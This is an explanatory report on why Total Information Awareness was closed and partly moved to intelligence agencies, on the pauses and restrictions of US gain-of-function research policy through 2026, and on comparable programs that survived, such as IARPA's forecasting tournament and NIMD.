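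Poindexter made the program harder to defend. As President Reagan's national security adviser, he had been at the centre of the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the proceeds to fund rebels in Nicaragua. A jury convicted him of lying to Congress about it, but an appeals court overturned the conviction. Now the Pentagon was asking Congress to trust his assurances about a system for searching private records. In *TIA Terminated, but NIMD Lives On* (Secrecy News, 2003), Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists noted that a similar intelligence program, Novel Intelligence from Massive Data, had no such "polarizing figure" and attracted little attention.

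The name and the logo also hurt the program. "Total Information Awareness" sounded like a plan to watch everyone, and the office's seal showed an eye on top of a pyramid gazing over the globe, above a Latin motto meaning "knowledge is power". The office probably did not expect public scrutiny when it chose them.

On 23 January 2003 the Senate adopted an amendment by Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who denounced the Policy Analysis Market six months later. The amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (2003), gave the secretary of defense, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence 60 days to report jointly on Total Information Awareness's spending, schedule, likely effectiveness and effects on privacy. Without the report, research funding would stop unless the president certified that the deadline was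 impracticable and that a halt would endanger national security. The final law, enacted in February, extended the deadline to 90 days, so the report was due on 20 May.

The amendment also barred any agency from deploying a TIA tool, or transferring one to another agency, until Congress specifically authorised and funded it. It exempted overseas military operations and foreign intelligence work against non-US persons.

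Research continued under the amendment. Wyden reminded the Senate in May that DARPA could keep working as long as it delivered the report on time, according to the Congressional Record (2003). Some accounts overstate the amendment's effect. In These Times' *Name Game* reported that Congress had "halted funding" in January, and the ACLU, which welcomed the amendment, described it as stopping development for 90 days.

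The Pentagon tried to reassure its critics. In February it set up an internal oversight board and an outside advisory committee of prominent lawyers and former officials. In May it delivered the report on the day it was due and renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness. DARPA said the old name had "created in some minds the impression" of a system for compiling dossiers on Americans. The research did not change, and critics saw little more than a relabelling.

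The Pentagon was also inconsistent about who would use the system, which gave members of Congress good reason to be unsure what they were paying for. In March, a senior Pentagon official, Paul McHale, testified that the military did not expect to operate it and would hand it to civilian law enforcement. DARPA's director later complained that the Inspector General should have said explicitly that DARPA was not building a system for domestic law enforcement. The auditors replied that senior officials had told them both police and intelligence agencies might use it.

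### The votes of July and September 2003

The House's July version of the 2004 defense spending bill restricted the program's deployment, as beSpacific's *Limitations on Total Information Awareness Program Deployment* records. The Senate's version, passed on 17 July, also banned spending on research. The administration objected that this "would deny an important potential tool in the war on terrorism", according to *Senate votes end terrorism awareness*.

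Supporters of the program thought Congress was deciding too early. The Heritage Foundation's *Senate Should Restore TIA Funding* argued that a ban on research would end the debate before anyone could assess whether the technology worked. The Manhattan Institute's *Privacy Paranoia* blamed a "media misinformation blitz". Heritage had a point about the timing, because the Pentagon's outside committee was still months from reporting. But the same argument could justify continuing almost any research program, and Congress had already given DARPA a chance to make its case in the May report.

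Eleven days after the Senate vote, the outcry over the Policy Analysis Market put Poindexter's office back on the front pages. The negotiators then sided with the Senate. The House approved the compromise on 24 September and the Senate the next day, and President Bush signed it on 30 September.

### What the law banned, and what it left

The ban in section 8131 of the U.S. Congress's *108th Congress Public Law 87* also covered the "individual components" DARPA had developed, so an agency could not avoid it by funding the parts separately.

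The negotiators' explanatory statement, printed in the Congressional Record, then named the projects that DARPA could keep:

- Bio-Event Advanced Leading Indicator Recognition Technology (Bio-ALIRT), which looked for early signs of biological attack.
- Rapid Analytic Wargaming, which simulated unconventional threats for training and planning.
- Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment, which tried to predict how terrorists would behave and react.
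- Automated Speech and Text Exploitation in Multiple Languages, a group of translation and speech projects.

Because the law covered TIA's components, the negotiators had to declare that these four projects were not components. DARPA had linked at least two of them, the biological surveillance project and Wargaming the Asymmetric Environment, directly to TIA in its own budget documents. The choice therefore depended more on how alarming each project seemed than on how it fitted into the system.

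The public text of the law exempted foreign intelligence tools and left only the details to the classified annex. Its restriction on using these tools applied to "deployment or implementation", so it did not limit research.

The exemption was also looser than the Senate's July version, printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003). The Senate had required Congress to approve transfers of TIA components to other agencies, except for deployments supporting foreign operations. The final law dropped that rule. The Senate had also allowed foreign intelligence use only against non-US persons, which excludes both citizens and permanent residents. The final law allowed use against any noncitizen, and allowed work conducted wholly overseas regardless of the target.

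In 2003, lawmakers directed that the DARPA program end and that some of its tools continue elsewhere. Press accounts often miss the second part. PR Watch's *TIA's Different Names, Same Spy Games*, for example, reported that the program "was not ended, as lawmakers directed in 2003" but merely moved and renamed. The public cannot check whether a particular project continued legally, because that depends on whether the classified annex covered it.

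### What moved to the intelligence agencies?

The best evidence that some work continued is the law itself and a statement by Senator Daniel Inouye on 25 September 2003. Inouye said that the negotiators had "agreed to allow this effort to continue", referring to classified data-mining programs that he considered important to fighting terrorism overseas. Neither the law nor Inouye identified the projects.

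Anonymous officials were the first to name projects that had continued. In February 2004, they told the Associated Press that these included projects from Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery, as summarised in Sniffen (2004), *Controversial Government Data Mining Research Lives On*. Their account is plausible because that software dealt mostly with intelligence reports, but readers cannot identify the sources.

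Two years later the reporter Shane Harris obtained documents about two transfers to the Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at NSA headquarters. The TIA prototype, an architecture meant to connect the other tools, became "Basketball". Genoa II, a set of tools to help analysts and officials anticipate attacks, became "Topsail". Harris told Democracy Now! that the same contractors had kept working on the prototype. PR Watch, citing Harris's article, puts the contracts at $19 million for the prototype and $3.7 million for Genoa II.

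The evidence for Basketball is stronger than the evidence for Topsail. A public Defense Department document showed that Basketball had funding until at least September 2004 and described it as a "closed-loop, end-to-end prototype system" for warning officials early and helping them decide. In *TIA Lives On*, Harris (2006) found the same description, word for word, in the 2002 contract documents for the TIA prototype. The public evidence for Topsail is Harris's account of the documents and a *Newsweek* report, quoted by SourceWatch, in which two unnamed officials said that the core of TIA survived under that name. Harris and the officials disagree about which project was the core.

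| What reportedly continued | Evidence | Type of source |
|---|---|---|
| Some data-analysis tools, not named | The 2003 law and Inouye's statement | Official record |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | Insiders who spoke to the Associated Press | Unnamed sources |
| The TIA prototype, as Basketball | Documents obtained by Harris, and a public document with matching wording | Official record of Basketball, with a named reporter making the link to TIA |
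| Genoa II, as Topsail | Documents obtained by Harris, and officials who spoke to *Newsweek* | A named reporter and unnamed sources |

The National Research Council's 2008 account of the transfer relied on Harris's article, as did many websites, so these later accounts add little independent evidence.

In February 2006, Wyden asked at a Senate hearing whether Poindexter's projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the director of the FBI said they did not know. Michael Hayden, who ran the NSA at the time of the closure, offered to answer "in closed session". Harris took this as a yes. A simple no probably would not have needed secrecy, but Hayden's offer does not confirm that the projects moved.

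There is no good evidence that the NSA used TIA's tools in its warrantless surveillance of Americans, which had become public two months earlier. Robert Popp, Poindexter's former deputy, told Harris that this had not happened under TIA, but he could not say what NSA staff had done on their own.

### Did the closure protect privacy?

Opponents of TIA believed Congress had stopped a dangerous system before anyone could use it. Senator Ron Wyden had called the original plan "the most far-reaching government surveillance plan in history", according to his office. The Pentagon had expected to hand a finished system to domestic law enforcement, but the closure meant agencies could lawfully use the surviving tools only for military operations abroad and foreign intelligence.

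The National Research Council judged the shutdown much less favourably, concluding that Congress had driven data mining at the Defense Department out of public view, freed it from the earlier legal restrictions and blocked funding for privacy research. It quoted the legal scholar K. A. Taipale, who had warned in 2003 that the defunding was "likely to be a pyrrhic victory". An open program would have let Congress and the public argue about the rules while engineers built them into the software.

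Inouye had said that the classified work would keep all the civil liberties safeguards of the foreign intelligence program. Those safeguards may have been real, but outsiders could not judge them. Under DARPA, anyone could read TIA's budget and schedule, and an outside committee was studying its effects on privacy. By 2006 Wyden, who sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, could not get a public answer on whether the projects still existed.

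That outside committee, the Technology and Privacy Advisory Committee, published its findings in March 2004, nearly six months after the closure. *Safeguarding Privacy in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2004) called TIA "a flawed effort to achieve worthwhile ends" and blamed DARPA for appearing insensitive to privacy and for describing the program inconsistently. It also warned that searching the records of Americans who had done nothing suspicious could become a modern form of the general searches that the Bill of Rights was written to prevent. The committee proposed ways to fix the program, as did the Inspector General's audit, which also came out after the closure and recommended a privacy assessment and a privacy ombudsman for any similar research.

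Not everything moved into secrecy. Doug Lenat, whose company Cycorp had worked for Poindexter's office, said the closure had left "an enormous seven-figure deficit" in its budget (Sniffen, 2004). The privacy projects fared worst. Teresa Lunt, who led the work at PARC, called the outcome "very inconsistent" because data-mining research went ahead without the tools meant to restrain it (Sniffen (2004), *Privacy protecting programs killed*).

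Congress was only partly to blame for that. *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns* (Sniffen, 2004) reported that Congress had "allowed the Bush administration to eliminate" two privacy projects, which implies that officials could have kept them. One was part of Genisys and the other part of Bio-ALIRT, according to *Privacy Safeguards Quietly Killed*. Negotiators had expressly spared Bio-ALIRT, but its privacy work still ended. Agencies that could use the surviving tools only for foreign operations probably saw little need to pay for software that hid Americans' identities. Five years after the closure, the National Research Council reported that no prototype of PARC's privacy appliance had become publicly available.

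## Why has gain-of-function research been paused, resumed and restricted again?

Gain-of-function research has stopped and restarted because officials never agreed for long on which experiments the term covers. Some definitions were so narrow that they excluded the experiments critics worried about most, while others were broad enough to include studies of ordinary diseases. Every stop since 2014 has also been an executive decision that a later administration could replace. The US government now refuses to fund any "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and about 40 projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended in mid-2025 were apparently still on hold in November 2026.

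### Seven decisions between 2012 and 2026

The dispute began in 2011, when scientists announced they had modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. H5N1 occasionally infects people but does not spread easily among them, and critics feared that the modified strain could start a pandemic if it escaped from a laboratory.

| Date | Trigger | Who decided | Scope | Condition for continuing |
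|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | The H5N1 experiments | Influenza researchers | Their own work on H5N1 transmission | Time for public discussion (60 days planned, about a year taken) |
| October 2014 | Accidents in federal laboratories | White House science office and the health department (HHS) | Experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals | A new government policy |
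| December 2017 | End of the review begun in 2014 | HHS | Proposals to enhance pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Review by an HHS panel before funding |
| May 2024 | COVID-19 and US-funded work in Wuhan | White House science office | More pathogens, including threats to crops and livestock | Extra review, to start in May 2025 |
| May 2025 | The dispute over the origins of COVID-19 | President Trump | Any infectious agent or toxin | A replacement policy within 120 days |
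| June 2025 | The president's order | NIH | Existing projects, ended in some foreign countries and suspended elsewhere | The replacement policy taking effect |
| July 2026 | The president's order | White House | All federally funded life sciences research | None for "dangerous" research; outside review for "potential" cases |

The scientists ended their own moratorium in January 2013. A month later the government issued new rules for research on H5N1 and certain other pathogens, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

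### The laboratory accidents of 2014

The 2014 pause followed a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories that summer. In June, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that staff had handled live anthrax bacteria they believed were dead. As many as 75 of its scientists may have been exposed, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. In July, the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1 bird flu, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the National Institutes of Health campus.

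Although none of these accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, they damaged the case for such work because its supporters were asking the public to trust laboratories like these. NIH said in its notice *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* that the accidents had led the government to "re-assess the risk/benefit calculus".

The government stopped new funding for the affected experiments and asked researchers who already had money to pause voluntarily. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many scientists and left them unsure how to proceed. NIH first identified 18 affected projects, according to HHS. Francis Collins, then NIH director, later said there were 21 and that the agency had exempted 10 of them, Donald McNeil reported in *The New York Times* in December 2017. About half the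 projects therefore waited up to three years and two months, and the rest restarted sooner because agency heads could exempt work they considered urgent.

### Why the 2017 review satisfied few critics

HHS lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals one at a time. Before funding the creation of an enhanced pandemic pathogen, an agency had to send the proposal to a departmental panel, which considered the risks, the benefits and whether the researchers could do the work safely. Klotz and Koblentz, two biosecurity specialists, thought the principles were reasonable but the process was too weak.

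The panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and approved almost all of them unchanged, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025). The agency that funded a project also decided whether to refer it to the panel.

A short list of cases might mean that few experiments were dangerous enough to qualify, or that agencies were not referring those that did. Outsiders could not tell which, because HHS published so little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, urged HHS in 2023 to explain who sat on the panel and how it applied its criteria. HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

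### How the COVID-19 origins dispute affected funding

An NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research group, helped fund work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH terminated the grant in April 2020, a week after President Trump promised at a press briefing to end it. The HHS inspector general later found the termination improper.

The Wuhan work also raised questions about the 2014 pause. An NIH committee had decided that the experiments fell outside it, according to emails obtained by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know and described in its article *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. Some of the hybrid viruses later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes. Officials testified that the work had not been gain-of-function research under the pause, and critics called the testimony false. Much of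 the dispute comes from the wording of the pause, which applied to experiments that "reasonably may be anticipated" to make a virus more dangerous. Whether it applied therefore depended on what scientists expected beforehand, while critics judged the work by its results.

Nobody has established how the COVID-19 pandemic began. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* reports that the CIA favoured a laboratory leak in January 2025, but with low confidence, and that many scientists think the virus came from animals at a market. The uncertainty was enough to change policy. COVID-19 also killed a tiny fraction of the people it infected, which weakened the old assumption that only very lethal viruses needed special review. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in *The New York Times* that critics saw this as a reason to oversee a broader set of viruses.

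The Biden administration's policy of May 2024 partly achieved this. It covered more studies than before, though fewer than an earlier draft that had alarmed many scientists, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's approach, gave it an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), but regretted that the public would still get little detail about risky projects.

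President Trump's order of May 2025 displaced that policy before it took effect. Jay Bhattacharya, the new NIH director, said at the signing that gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics". The dispute over the pandemic's origins has stayed in the news since then. Anthony Fauci had led the NIH institute that funds most pathogen research. On 29 July 2026, the day after the government released its new policy, he declined to answer dozens of questions from senators about the pandemic, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026).

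### Why did a ban on dangerous viruses stop tuberculosis research?

On 18 June 2025 NIH began applying the president's order to existing projects and gave grantees until 30 June to report any of their work that the order covered. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) states that the agency would accept no requests for exceptions, so projects could not be exempted as 10 had been after 2014.

In July NIH suspended about 40 projects. Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 that concerned the disease. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. Almost none of the projects involved viruses, and Britschgi reports that even critics of gain-of-function research panned the list.

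There are two accounts of how this happened. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who has long opposed the experiments, said that NIH's virology staff had "simply nullified the executive order" by not reporting their own projects. NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had listed possible cases, then wrongly shortened the list by judging for themselves which were dangerous. The agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list, according to the statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

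If NIH's account is right, the tuberculosis projects were suspended because the agency stopped its specialists from using their judgment. Research on how a bacterium resists drugs can easily match the wording of the president's order. Judging whether the result could plausibly harm society takes a specialist, and Memoli's instruction removed that step. Ebright's complaint might still be correct, because even a full list of what staff had identified would omit anything they had never reported.

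Memoli also sent the White House a letter listing 172 more awards for possible suspension. Later reports still put the number of suspended projects at about 40, so NIH probably did not suspend most of the 172. ASM (2025), the microbiologists' professional society, told NIH in a letter on behalf of 40 organisations that the suspensions would slow work on treatments and diagnostics.

### The seven outcomes in the 2026 policy

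The White House was almost 11 months late in meeting its 2 September 2025 deadline for a replacement policy. Two advisers who had worked on the rules for NIH, Bryce Nickels and Edward Hammond, lost their posts in August 2025. Nickels told Britschgi that officials had mostly argued over how much the public would see, and whether agencies could bypass the ban on national security grounds.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, though officials released it on 28 July. A project is "dangerous" if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

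1. making the agent more harmful;
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
3. making it resist useful drugs or other treatments, or escape detection;
4. making it more stable, or better able to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. creating or reviving an eradicated or extinct agent.

Second, the work must be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that overwhelms the health system. The first outcome explicitly includes "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life.

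The list alone would cover much of ordinary microbiology. Scientists who study drug resistance often work with resistant strains, and those who adapt a human virus to mice to test a treatment change its host. The second condition is supposed to separate such work from experiments that could cause an epidemic, but it requires predicting what a modified microbe will do, and experts often disagree about that.

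The policy classes research as "potentially" dangerous if it "could potentially result in" one of the outcomes, with serious consequences for society. Agencies may fund such research after an independent federal board has checked that it does not pose a "substantial risk", a term the policy does not define. The policy does define "potential", as a likelihood that experts would call "non-trivial", which excludes outcomes that are possible but highly unlikely. Suppose specialists think there is a one in 20 chance that an experiment will make a virus spread more easily. Most would probably call that non-trivial, so the project would need review. If the board also considers the risk substantial, the government cannot fund the project.

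Some passages are also hard to reconcile. Agencies may fund potentially dangerous research after review, but the policy's definition of the safety plan for such research states that it is "not a plan on how to allow" that research. A footnote tells reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits against harm to society, so a sympathetic board could approve a vaccine project that a stricter one would reject. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying that the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive".

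The penalties will probably make universities cautious. If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the lead scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise or report such a change can lose its current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have certified as safe. A researcher may drop a borderline idea and study something else, which wouldn't be counted as a cancellation.

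The new board fixes one fault of the 2017 system, which let the funding agency decide not to refer its own projects. Agencies must now send scientists' declarations to the board, including those that report no danger. The board will publish an annual report on its recommendations, though it may withhold sensitive details.

### Have the board and the guidance appeared?

Agencies had 90 days to set up the review board and 120 days to issue guidance to universities. Counted from the date on the policy, these deadlines were 18 October and 17 November 2026. Another passage of the policy allows 180 days for agencies' guidance, which would make the deadline 16 January 2027, but NIH has used the 120-day figure.

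The board was probably late. By early December there had been no public report of the board or the guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes whose newest entry dates from 16 November, still placed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page listed no guidance either. Officials could have set up the board without announcing it, and the guidance may have come out on time, since it was not due until the day after Harvard's latest entry.

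NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that it would lift the suspension once both the guidance and the review system were in place. In September, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that the 40 projects were still suspended, that about half of them related to tuberculosis, and that NIH had also stopped some antibody research. No project is known to have been released, so the suspension has lasted about 17 months.

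The projects cannot resume as soon as the suspension is lifted, because each must then go through the new review process. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to form review committees, and the federal board should take up to 90 days after it receives the papers. If a project's review took all of that time, the decision would come in mid-April 2027, about 21 months after NIH suspended the project.

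### What have the experiments contributed?

Supporters argue that the experiments show which natural mutations to watch for. The H5N1 studies identified types of mutation that could let the virus spread through the air between mammals. Health agencies can look for similar mutations in samples from infected animals, and prepare vaccines or tighten controls if they find them. Knowing what to look for has become more pressing since H5N1 spread to American dairy cattle. According to GAO, the United States confirmed 41 human cases linked to dairy herds between 2024 and December 2025.

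The U.S. Government (2014) credited gain-of-function studies with helping it assess which emerging microbes could cause a pandemic, even as it announced the 2014 pause. One of the reports GAO reviewed stated that some of this knowledge cannot be obtained any other way.

Critics reply that nature may never produce the strain made in the laboratory. One expert told GAO that the experiments have no practical benefit because scientists develop vaccines and drugs in response to threats they find in nature. A 2022 article that GAO reviewed found no evidence that earlier coronavirus experiments had helped predict epidemic strains or choose the strain for COVID-19 vaccines.

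Specialists disagree about how useful the research has been. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed thought it had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. GAO chose them for their range of views, so their answers don't show how opinion divides across the field.

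Supporters and critics disagree partly because they count different things as benefits. Supporters count any finding that later adds to the understanding of a virus, while critics want a direct path from the experiment to an approved product. Few basic studies of any kind would meet the critics' standard. But the supporters' standard is too low for experiments that could cause a pandemic, because it ignores what safer methods might have found.

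In 2013, for example, researchers isolated a natural coronavirus from a horseshoe bat and showed that it could infect human cells. In 2015, others built a hybrid virus and found that it could infect cells from human airways. Both studies suggested that bat coronaviruses might threaten people, but the first did so without making a new virus. Defenders of the second study therefore need to show what it added. They can fairly answer that the 2013 study tested one natural virus, and that a hybrid can show whether parts of other viruses pose the same threat.

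### How likely is an accident to start a pandemic?

In 2014, Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, published a widely discussed risk estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. They used government records from American high-containment laboratories, which showed four accidental infections in at most 2,044 laboratory-years, or about a 0.2 percent chance of an infection per laboratory per year. Using published influenza models, they estimated a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak.

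Multiplying the two figures gives the annual risk from one laboratory:

- Low estimate: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.
- High estimate: 0.002 × 0.60 = 0.0012, or about 1 in 830.

If ten laboratories did such work for ten years, the total risk would be between 1 and 11 percent. Few people would accept that risk for a virus that might kill millions.

The estimate assumes that laboratories doing these experiments have accidents as often as the average high-containment laboratory, and that a virus adapted to ferrets would spread among people about as well as ordinary influenza. If either assumption is wrong, the true risk could be much lower. But it could be higher if laboratories failed to report some infections.

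Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two H5N1 teams, replied in 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He argued that average figures did not apply to his Rotterdam laboratory, where vaccinated staff wore respirators and kept infected animals in sealed cabinets. The laboratory could also quarantine exposed workers and give them antiviral drugs. After allowing for each precaution, he estimated that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

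Fouchier was right that a well-equipped laboratory should be safer than average. But his figure is more than three million times lower than the low estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby, and no laboratory has operated long enough to support it. A number that small comes from multiplying the failure probabilities of several precautions as if each would fail independently. In real accidents, several often fail together. The CDC staff who sent out the contaminated flu sample in 2014 did not know it contained H5N1, so nobody had reason to take the precautions H5N1 requires. The risk for a careful laboratory is probably below the 2014 estimate, but the available data are not enough to estimate how far below.

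Experience does not settle the question either. The literature GAO reviewed identified no outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. One of the eight experts believed "beyond a reasonable doubt" that it had caused COVID-19, while another thought a laboratory accident was possible but a natural origin was also plausible. Even if no accident has caused an outbreak so far, that is weak reassurance, because at the 2014 estimate's rate, ten laboratories working for a decade would have about a nine in ten chance of causing no pandemic.

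### Why the field kept coming back

Gain-of-function research is a method that scientists use in many separate grants, often for one experiment within a larger study of a disease. Officials therefore can't stop it by cancelling one contract, as DARPA could with the Policy Analysis Market, or by closing one office, as Congress could with Total Information Awareness. They have to define the research and then find it, and they have depended heavily on scientists and program staff to identify their own projects.

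Unlike the two DARPA programs, gain-of-function research also has defenders among universities, professional societies and patient groups, which depend on infectious disease research. They objected when the 2025 suspensions affected tuberculosis research, and new outbreaks help them make their case. Allen Segal of ASM responded to the 2026 policy by arguing that the country should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of "taking the risk of prohibiting research", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

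Outbreaks help both supporters and opponents of gain-of-function research. H5N1 in cattle is a reason to study how flu viruses adapt, while COVID-19 persuaded many people that a laboratory might already have caused a catastrophe. People will make both arguments again when the next new virus appears, whatever rules are in force.

The way officials stopped the research also made it easier to restart. When they announced the stops in 2014 and 2025, they set a condition for resuming the work each time. Congress has considered stricter measures, including a ban on grants to institutions that do such research and an independent board to approve risky projects, but the executive branch ordered the stops. Even the 2026 policy applies mainly to federal money, and its drafters acknowledged that ending privately funded research would require a new law.

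## Which similar programs survived, and which did not?

Several programs with the same aims as the Policy Analysis Market (PAM) and Total Information Awareness (TIA) outlived them. US intelligence agencies later ran large forecasting projects and kept funding a data-analysis program that resembled TIA. The government also expanded its research on biological threats after reporters exposed it in 2001. Three other programs ended after criticism, though probably only two of them ended because of it.

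| Program | Sponsor | Known cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) | Intelligence agencies' research office | $2.2 million for one of several teams | Tournament ran from 2011 to 2015 |
| Novel Intelligence from Massive Data | Another intelligence research office | $64 million over three and a half years | Continued after Congress closed TIA |
| Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson | CIA and Defense Department | Not given in the 2001 disclosure | Threat research expanded |
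| Project Camelot | US Army | "Multimillion-dollar" plan | Cancelled in July 1965 |
| Human Terrain System | US Army | At least $726 million | Ended in September 2014 |
| DEEP VZN | US foreign aid agency | $125 million planned, $7.6 million spent | Ended in July 2023 |

### Why a list of cancellations is not enough

PAM, TIA and gain-of-function research all required something that looks harmful at first sight. These three cases alone can't show that alarming methods get programs cancelled, because such methods may be just as common among programs that survived. Choosing cases by their outcome and then looking for the cause in whatever they share is a mistake that social scientists call selecting on the dependent variable.

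Even if every cancelled program is a small contract, small contracts may not be more vulnerable than large ones. In a hypothetical group of 100 risky programs, 91 are small contracts and 9 are large. Officials cancel 10 programs, all of them small. They have then cancelled 11 percent of the small programs and none of the large ones, but with so few large programs, a gap like that would arise by chance more than a third of the time.

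Surviving programs are harder to study than cancelled ones. A cancellation produces hearings, votes and headlines, while a program that continues quietly may leave almost no public record, especially if it is classified. The six cases in the table are not a random sample, because each attracted enough attention for someone to write about it, so they can't be used to estimate how often programs survive. But a single surviving program is enough to show that a trait thought to guarantee cancellation does not always lead to it.

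### Forecasting without the bets

In 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began two projects that, like PAM, aimed to forecast foreign events by pooling many people's judgments. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes both. One was a prediction market on the agencies' classified network. The other, ACE, paid outside research teams to compete at combining forecasts. Most of ACE's work used prediction polls, in which people state a probability directly instead of trading contracts.

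One ACE team nearly rebuilt PAM. George Mason University (2011) announced a $2.2 million contract for the team, which ran a market in combined forecasts, the technique PAM had planned to use. The university's biographical page *Robin D. Hanson* lists Hanson as a principal architect of both markets. The new market covered about 100 questions on foreign events at a time, according to *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2013). Its roughly 300 monthly users shared about $3,000 a month, with no extra pay for accurate forecasts.

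Flat payments meant that nobody could win money on a coup or an attack, which was what had most offended the senators in 2003. The classified market avoided the problem by using points instead of money. Neither project provoked an outcry like the one over PAM.

The tournament produced the evidence that PAM never had time to collect. Six teams answered hundreds of questions about events months to a year away, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

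The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained its volunteers to avoid common biases and to start from how often similar events had happened before. It also put them in groups and gave more weight to people with the best records. IARPA (2017) released the team's data, including millions of forecasts, and reported that the average forecast of the most accurate forecasters was better than individual forecasts. AI Impacts ranks past performance as the best guide to future accuracy, ahead of subject expertise.

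The classified market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Samotin and colleagues report that it was less accurate than ACE but more accurate than traditional intelligence reports. The comparison with intelligence reports is open to doubt because five analysts estimated what probability each report implied after writing down their own forecasts on the same questions. Their own opinions could easily have influenced those estimates. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, argued that the study had not established the market's advantage.

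Intelligence agencies made little use of either project. One official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. The National Intelligence Council took charge of it for a time, then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders thought running a completed system was outside their research role. The market's funding lapsed in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals what had gone wrong. Sixty percent gave answers that pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts having little to gain professionally from using the forecasts. Fifty-six percent said decision-makers had little interest in numerical probabilities, and 48 percent said people did not know how accurate the forecasts were. The researchers recruited most of them through their own contacts and earlier forecasting projects, so other officials might disagree. But the market's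 history suggests that a program can avoid public anger and still end because no office wants to run it.

### The data-mining program that Congress left alone

Novel Intelligence from Massive Data (NIMD) survived even though it was similar to TIA, which Congress closed. The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA) sponsored NIMD and also took over parts of TIA. Researchers were to build software that could find useful information in databases, text, audio, video and maps. These collections would typically hold a petabyte or more, enough to store every book in the Library of Congress more than 50 times, according to *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004).

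ARDA awarded the $64 million in contracts in September 2002 to more than a dozen companies and universities, at least six of which had also worked for Poindexter. Spread evenly, the money came to about $18 million a year, compared with $137.5 million for all of Poindexter's projects in fiscal 2003. ARDA said it gave its researchers no government or private data, but this differed little from TIA, since DARPA also used invented data for many of its tests.

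NIMD was obscure but not secret. ARDA had a website, and in July 2003 a trade publication wrote that NIMD was "roaring down a parallel research track to TIA". Secrecy News noted the article that September, but few people outside the field took up the story, and NIMD had no one as prominent as Poindexter to draw attention to it. In February 2004 Steven Aftergood, who wrote Secrecy News, told Sniffen that the whole congressional action "looks like a shell game".

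NIMD also had the advantage of being funded from the secret foreign intelligence budget, which the 2003 law deliberately protected. Congress could therefore close Poindexter's office without deciding anything about ARDA. NIMD was still running five months after TIA closed, and its contracts were due to last until about March 2006.

### Biodefence research after the 2001 disclosure

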